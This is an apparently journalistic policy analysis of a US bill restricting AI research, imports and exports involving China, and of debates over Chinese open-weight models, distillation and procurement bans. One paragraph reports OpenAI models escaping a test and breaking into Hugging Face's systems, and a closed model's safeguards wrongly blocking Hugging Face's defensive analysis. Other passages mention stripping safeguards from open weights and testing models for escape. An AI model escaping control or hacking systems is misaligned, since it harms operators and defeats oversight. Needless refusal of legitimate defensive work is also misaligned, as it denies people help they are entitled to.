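Suppose an American professor writes a conference paper with a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua is an entity of concern because it is a Chinese university, and a student in one of its laboratories probably works "for, or on behalf of" it. The ban would apply equally to a paper on finding tumors in X-rays and one on guiding missiles. Even if studying at a university doesn't count as working for it, the ban's second clause forbids sending research information directly to China, whoever receives it. Emailing the student a draft would therefore break the law, although current export rules specifically protect that email.

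The bill would also cause trouble for NeurIPS, which is run by a San Diego foundation and had Tsinghua as its top contributor in 2025. Every paper Tsinghua submits would be research information coming directly from an entity of concern. According to The Wire China, NeurIPS announced in March 2026 that it would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions, and Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott. The organizers reversed the decision after four days and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, but one of the bodies still refused to count NeurIPS papers when assessing its scientists. The bill would make a much wider exclusion permanent, since it covers every Chinese university.

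The bill bans AI research "within" China, with or without a partner, so Microsoft would have to stop AI work at Microsoft Research Asia's Beijing laboratory as soon as the bill became law. McGuireWoods noted that the bill does not exempt exchanges between Americans inside China. Microsoft would lose a lot of research. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits Microsoft Research Asia with 612 papers written with universities at leading conferences, more than any other company laboratory. Gupta and Reddie also warn of this loss, but they blame the investment ban, which applies only to entities with military, surveillance or human rights problems, rather than the research ban, which would close the laboratory.

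The hardest case is a Chinese doctoral student in California who is still finishing a project with a former supervisor in Beijing. Gupta and Reddie ask whether American laboratories could take such students at all, since they might later go home. The research ban would allow it, because it covers Chinese nationals only if they work for or on behalf of an entity of concern, and a possible future job in China doesn't count. A student on a visa is not a "United States person," so the ban does not bind the student. It does bind the American adviser, who would be at risk after joining the Beijing project. An adviser who only knew about the project would be safer, though the bill's loose wording on aiding and abetting leaves some doubt.

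The export ban is a bigger threat to this student because it also applies to foreigners, who could go to prison for willfully sending unpublished AI code to Beijing. The Commerce Department's existing rules treat showing controlled source code to a Chinese student in California as an export to China. If the department treated AI code the same way under the ban, such students could hardly work in American AI laboratories. That would be a serious loss, since researchers from China have long been among the largest contributors to American AI research, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) point out in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

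Finished papers would be safe, because nothing in the bill applies to earlier conduct and the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. This contradicts Gupta and Reddie's claim that past collaborations would be "retroactively considered problematic." But a team halfway through a project would have to stop at once.

### Deportation for an offense without a prison term

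The immigration clause would affect a narrow group, mainly permanent residents, along with refugees and people with asylum. Only United States persons can commit the research offense, which excludes students and visitors on visas, and the government cannot deport citizens.

Noncitizens would face immigration consequences out of proportion to the sentence. The offense carries no prison term, so federal law would class it as an infraction, below a misdemeanor, but a clause in the bill would make it an aggravated felony under immigration law. Some crimes count as aggravated felonies only if the sentence is at least a year, but the bill sets no such threshold. A permanent resident with a conviction could not ask an immigration judge to cancel the deportation because of family ties or decades in the country, and could not become a citizen. A civil fine alone would not trigger the clause, which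 requires a criminal conviction. According to U.S. Congress materials, the clause describes the offense as research "on behalf of the People's Republic of China," but it would also cover ordinary co-authorship.

### The security argument and a narrower rule

Supporters of a ban can fairly say that research partners exchange more than they publish, including unfinished code, practical know-how and accounts of what didn't work. Military links can also be hard to see. ASPI recalls its 2018 report on Australian universities that had worked with China's military, often through "seemingly civilian universities." NSDD-189 relied partly on a study that found that universities were a minor source of Soviet technology gains, but American scientists work with Chinese universities far more closely than they ever did with Soviet ones.

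This is a good argument for controlling unpublished work but a weak one for banning joint papers, because China's army can read those whether or not an American helped write them. Americans also learn from these partnerships. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that China now leads in so much of science that a blanket cutoff would hurt American innovation and security.

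Congress could narrow the rule using material already in the bill, by applying the investment ban's narrower test to research partners and exempting work that the researchers intend to publish. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, suggest sorting collaborations by risk and ruling out only the most dangerous, so that scientists don't have to rely on vague federal advisories.

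Under such a rule, the professor could publish the X-ray paper with the Tsinghua student. Tsinghua also does defense research, so officials would have to look at the particular laboratory, not just the university. They would scrutinize a project with Beihang University, an aeronautics school on the Entity List, much more closely. Microsoft could keep publishing from Beijing but could not help build surveillance systems there. The doctoral student could finish the old project after telling the American university about it, but could not send home unpublished code from a sensitive project.

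Officials would misjudge some partners, and a supporter of Hawley's bill could reasonably say that a total ban avoids that problem. But Gupta and Reddie describe the Justice and Commerce teams that would enforce it as "threadbare," and those teams would have to police X-ray papers as well as missile research.

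## Would a ban achieve its aim, and what has Washington tried instead?

Hawley wanted to stop American money, data and know-how from strengthening China. Downloading a free Chinese model moves technology the other way, into the United States. Banning downloads would therefore serve his aim only indirectly, by depriving Chinese developers of some American users.

### What China gains when Americans use its models

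The concern about Americans' data reaching China applies to DeepSeek's app but not to weights that Americans run themselves. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, warned that DeepSeek was sending Americans' data "straight into the hands of the CCP," according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025). Congress can restrict the app without restricting the weights. ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* described a proposal to ban the app from those devices, which two House members introduced in February 2025.

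Chinese developers earn nothing directly from free weights, but Americans do pay them for hosted services, and some may soon pay to run the weights themselves. In a joint report published on November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The best argument that an import ban would serve Hawley's aim is that it would cut off both kinds of income. But it might not slow Chinese developers much. The committees also found that the leading ones already run at a heavy loss, with support from state funds and subsidized computing.

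Know-how mostly leaves the country through distillation, a common technique in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The House committees wrote that Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' answers. A ban on downloads would do nothing to stop this. Hawley's export ban might legally cover it, but would be hard to enforce because the people responsible are in China and hide their identities.

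American AI companies are better placed to stop the copying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent. Those are the company's own figures, and it acknowledged losing revenue and disrupting some legitimate customers. Congress could also punish the copiers. Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would have the government identify them and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

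### The House committees' case for restriction

The November report's case for restricting Chinese models is stronger than Hawley's because it concerns what happens to Americans who use them. The committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

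The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argued that AI models will be harder to find, because a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also worried about dependence, because Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and companies that have built their products around cheap Chinese AI could face higher prices later.

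The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, although it may lose access to later versions. The chairmen also estimated that replacing a model can take months, while removing Huawei's equipment took years. And officials would struggle to enforce an import ban against derivative models (those made by modifying, compressing or merging another model, or by training on its outputs) if they are so hard to trace.

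The committees investigated the risks and also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Their 12 recommendations include building one and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of the recommendations that Smalley lists would ban private downloads.

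### How dangerous are the models?

The evidence on hacking changed quickly during 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on general benchmarks. But the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

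By September, Zhipu, another Chinese company, had a more capable model. The House committees cited an American AI developer's finding that this model, Zhipu's newest open-weight one, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

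These findings don't contradict the July evaluation, which tested a different model. The claim about Mythos Preview comes from one of Zhipu's American competitors, and NIST compared Zhipu's model only with other open-weight ones. The chairmen concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, though their own example suggests a lag of about five months. More importantly, they said anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

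That is a serious danger, but an American import ban would do little about it. The chairmen pointed to South Korea, where someone hacked several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Hawley's ban would not have kept the model from that attacker. A criminal in the United States who is willing to hack a bank is also unlikely to obey a software import ban.

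A ban could even hurt companies defending themselves against cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyze the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Under Hawley's bill, a company in the same position could use a Chinese model only if a copy was already in the country or the Commerce Department allowed an import.

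The risk of hidden flaws is different because it falls on the Americans who use the models. A model that writes code might introduce security holes, and the committees warned that ordinary tests may miss them. But researchers need the weights to look for such flaws, and the import ban has no research exception. The ban would also keep American developers from studying their rivals' newest models, as Brooks complained.

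### Could the government enforce a ban?

Nobody can recall the copies of Chinese models already in circulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that the files are on public download sites and file-sharing networks, and that companies can run them offline, where regulators can't see them. Companies also retrain and compress models until it is hard to separate the Chinese model from the American one. The government could more easily restrict DeepSeek's app by blocking payments and removing it from app stores, though some people would get around this by disguising their location.

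A ban could still have a large effect without stopping every download. Airbnb and Microsoft have lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose, so they would probably comply. The ban would be less effective against hobbyists and criminals, but few people can run the largest models at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

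A ban would raise costs for companies that use Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) for its V4-Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. The typical saving is smaller, because Fable 5 was a top-priced model and many tasks don't need one. Companies that run open weights themselves also have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. But the savings can still be large. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half with the help of GLM-5.2 and Kimi, even as its use of AI rose sharply.

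American developers are trying to fill the gap. Zhou reported that Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in October 2026. If such models become good and cheap enough, companies will have less reason to use Chinese ones, and a ban would do them less harm.

### The July 2026 letter

The release of Kimi K3 revived talk in Washington of a ban, and much of the industry objected. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, had 25 signers at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and let more people find and fix security flaws. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or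 reverse." But they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still support restrictions on Chinese models alone. The list of signers is therefore weaker evidence of opposition to a ban on Chinese models than it looks. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did share the letter to argue against such a ban, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

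Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although both mostly sell closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a post opposing a ban on open-weight models as protectionist and ineffective. He wanted limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation by Chinese companies, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that open models favor defenders, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

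Everyone in this argument had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Replit, another signer, builds its products on other companies' models. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its prices. Just Security argued that Anthropic's position could indirectly remove its main open-weight competitors if officials banned Chinese models over unproven copying claims. That concern about how officials might use the distillation argument is fair, but the safety tests Amodei proposed would apply to Anthropic too.

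The public positions may be incomplete. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarized a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Axios that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times.

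### What officials considered and dropped

The administration had already rejected several restrictions in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials considered:

- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
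- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers over supply chains
- an official security advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese AI

Officials who worried about stifling innovation killed all four. The liability order would have put the burden on cloud companies, which might have dropped Chinese models rather than promise that nothing would go wrong. It would have had little effect on people running a model at home.

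The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, and Just Security found it puzzling that officials would use export controls against imports. Axios reported that listing a developer would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license," but Zhipu's listing has not kept Americans from using its weights. Coinbase and Hugging Face both used its GLM-5.2. A listing could still frighten companies away or stop them from doing business with the developer.

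Officials returned to the subject in July 2026, when, according to the Times, they discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions over distillation, and officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 had come out too late to make much difference to Kimi K3. After the industry objected, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

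In August the White House settled on a voluntary system for reviewing closed models before release. The system explicitly excluded released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had still not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation.

The latest idea is a milder one, to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters in November that officials were considering it (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Disclosure would help customers and investigators find Chinese models only if companies know which models are in the software they buy.

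### Narrower laws and proposals

Congress has restricted the government's own use of Chinese AI. Section 1532 of the 2026 defense law bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign companies, with waivers for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* classifies the section as applying mainly to government, not the private sector.

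Later proposals mostly follow the same approach. Zhou describes two, the China FIREWALL Act and section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill. The table compares them with Hawley's bill, a House bill covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), and Just Security's proposal to test all models.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What it covers | Derivative models | Penalty | Status |
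|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill (S.321) | Everyone for imports and exports; Americans for research and investment | Importing or exporting AI technology, joint research, some investment | No rule | Up to 20 years in prison for willful imports, exports or investment; fines | In committee since January 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal agencies; software vendors indirectly | Government use or purchase of models from "foreign entities of concern" | Covers software built on a restricted model | No criminal penalty described; vendors lose federal sales | Introduced October 1, 2026; not law by mid-October |
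| Section 1651, Senate defense bill (S. 4784) | Defense Department; its suppliers indirectly | Buying, deploying or using models from ten named Chinese companies and others | Covers models substantially derived from restricted ones, including by distillation | No criminal penalty described; suppliers lose defense sales | Reported to the Senate June 15, 2026; not law by mid-October |
| September 2026 House bill | Apparently only the government | Promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones | No rule described | None described | Advancing in early September 2026 |
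| Just Security's proposal | Developers of all AI models, American or foreign | Offering a model that has not passed safety tests | No rule described | Exclusion or withdrawal from the US market | A published proposal, not a bill |

Only Hawley's bill would clearly threaten individual users with prison. A student could download Qwen at home under either procurement proposal, but a software company might have to remove the model from any product it sells to the government. Zhou expects a wider chilling effect, because companies that serve both government and private customers may not want to maintain two versions.

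The two procurement proposals also cover derivative models, which Hawley's bill does not address. Section 1651, the more specific of the two, would cover a restricted model that someone had retrained, compressed or merged with another, so a supplier could not avoid the rule by giving DeepSeek's model an American name. But the word "substantially" is open to dispute, and the Pentagon would still have to find out how a supplier had trained its model. The FIREWALL Act has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, so government researchers could keep testing Chinese models for flaws.

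Section 1651 probably has the best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes a defense bill every year, usually in December. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the Armed Services Committee sent the Senate's version to the full chamber in June, but House and Senate negotiators could still change or drop the section. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its term ends in January, they will lapse along with Hawley's.

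Just Security's proposal would also cover private use, but testers would judge models by what they can do instead of where they come from. They would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it could escape human control. They would not need a Chinese developer's cooperation to test open weights, and NIST has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. If a model failed, officials could order an American cloud company to withdraw it, but they could not remove it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

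Just Security also suggests that American companies file complaints about copying with the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. That would probably not work for downloads, because the court in *ClearCorrect* held that the commission has no power over files sent electronically.
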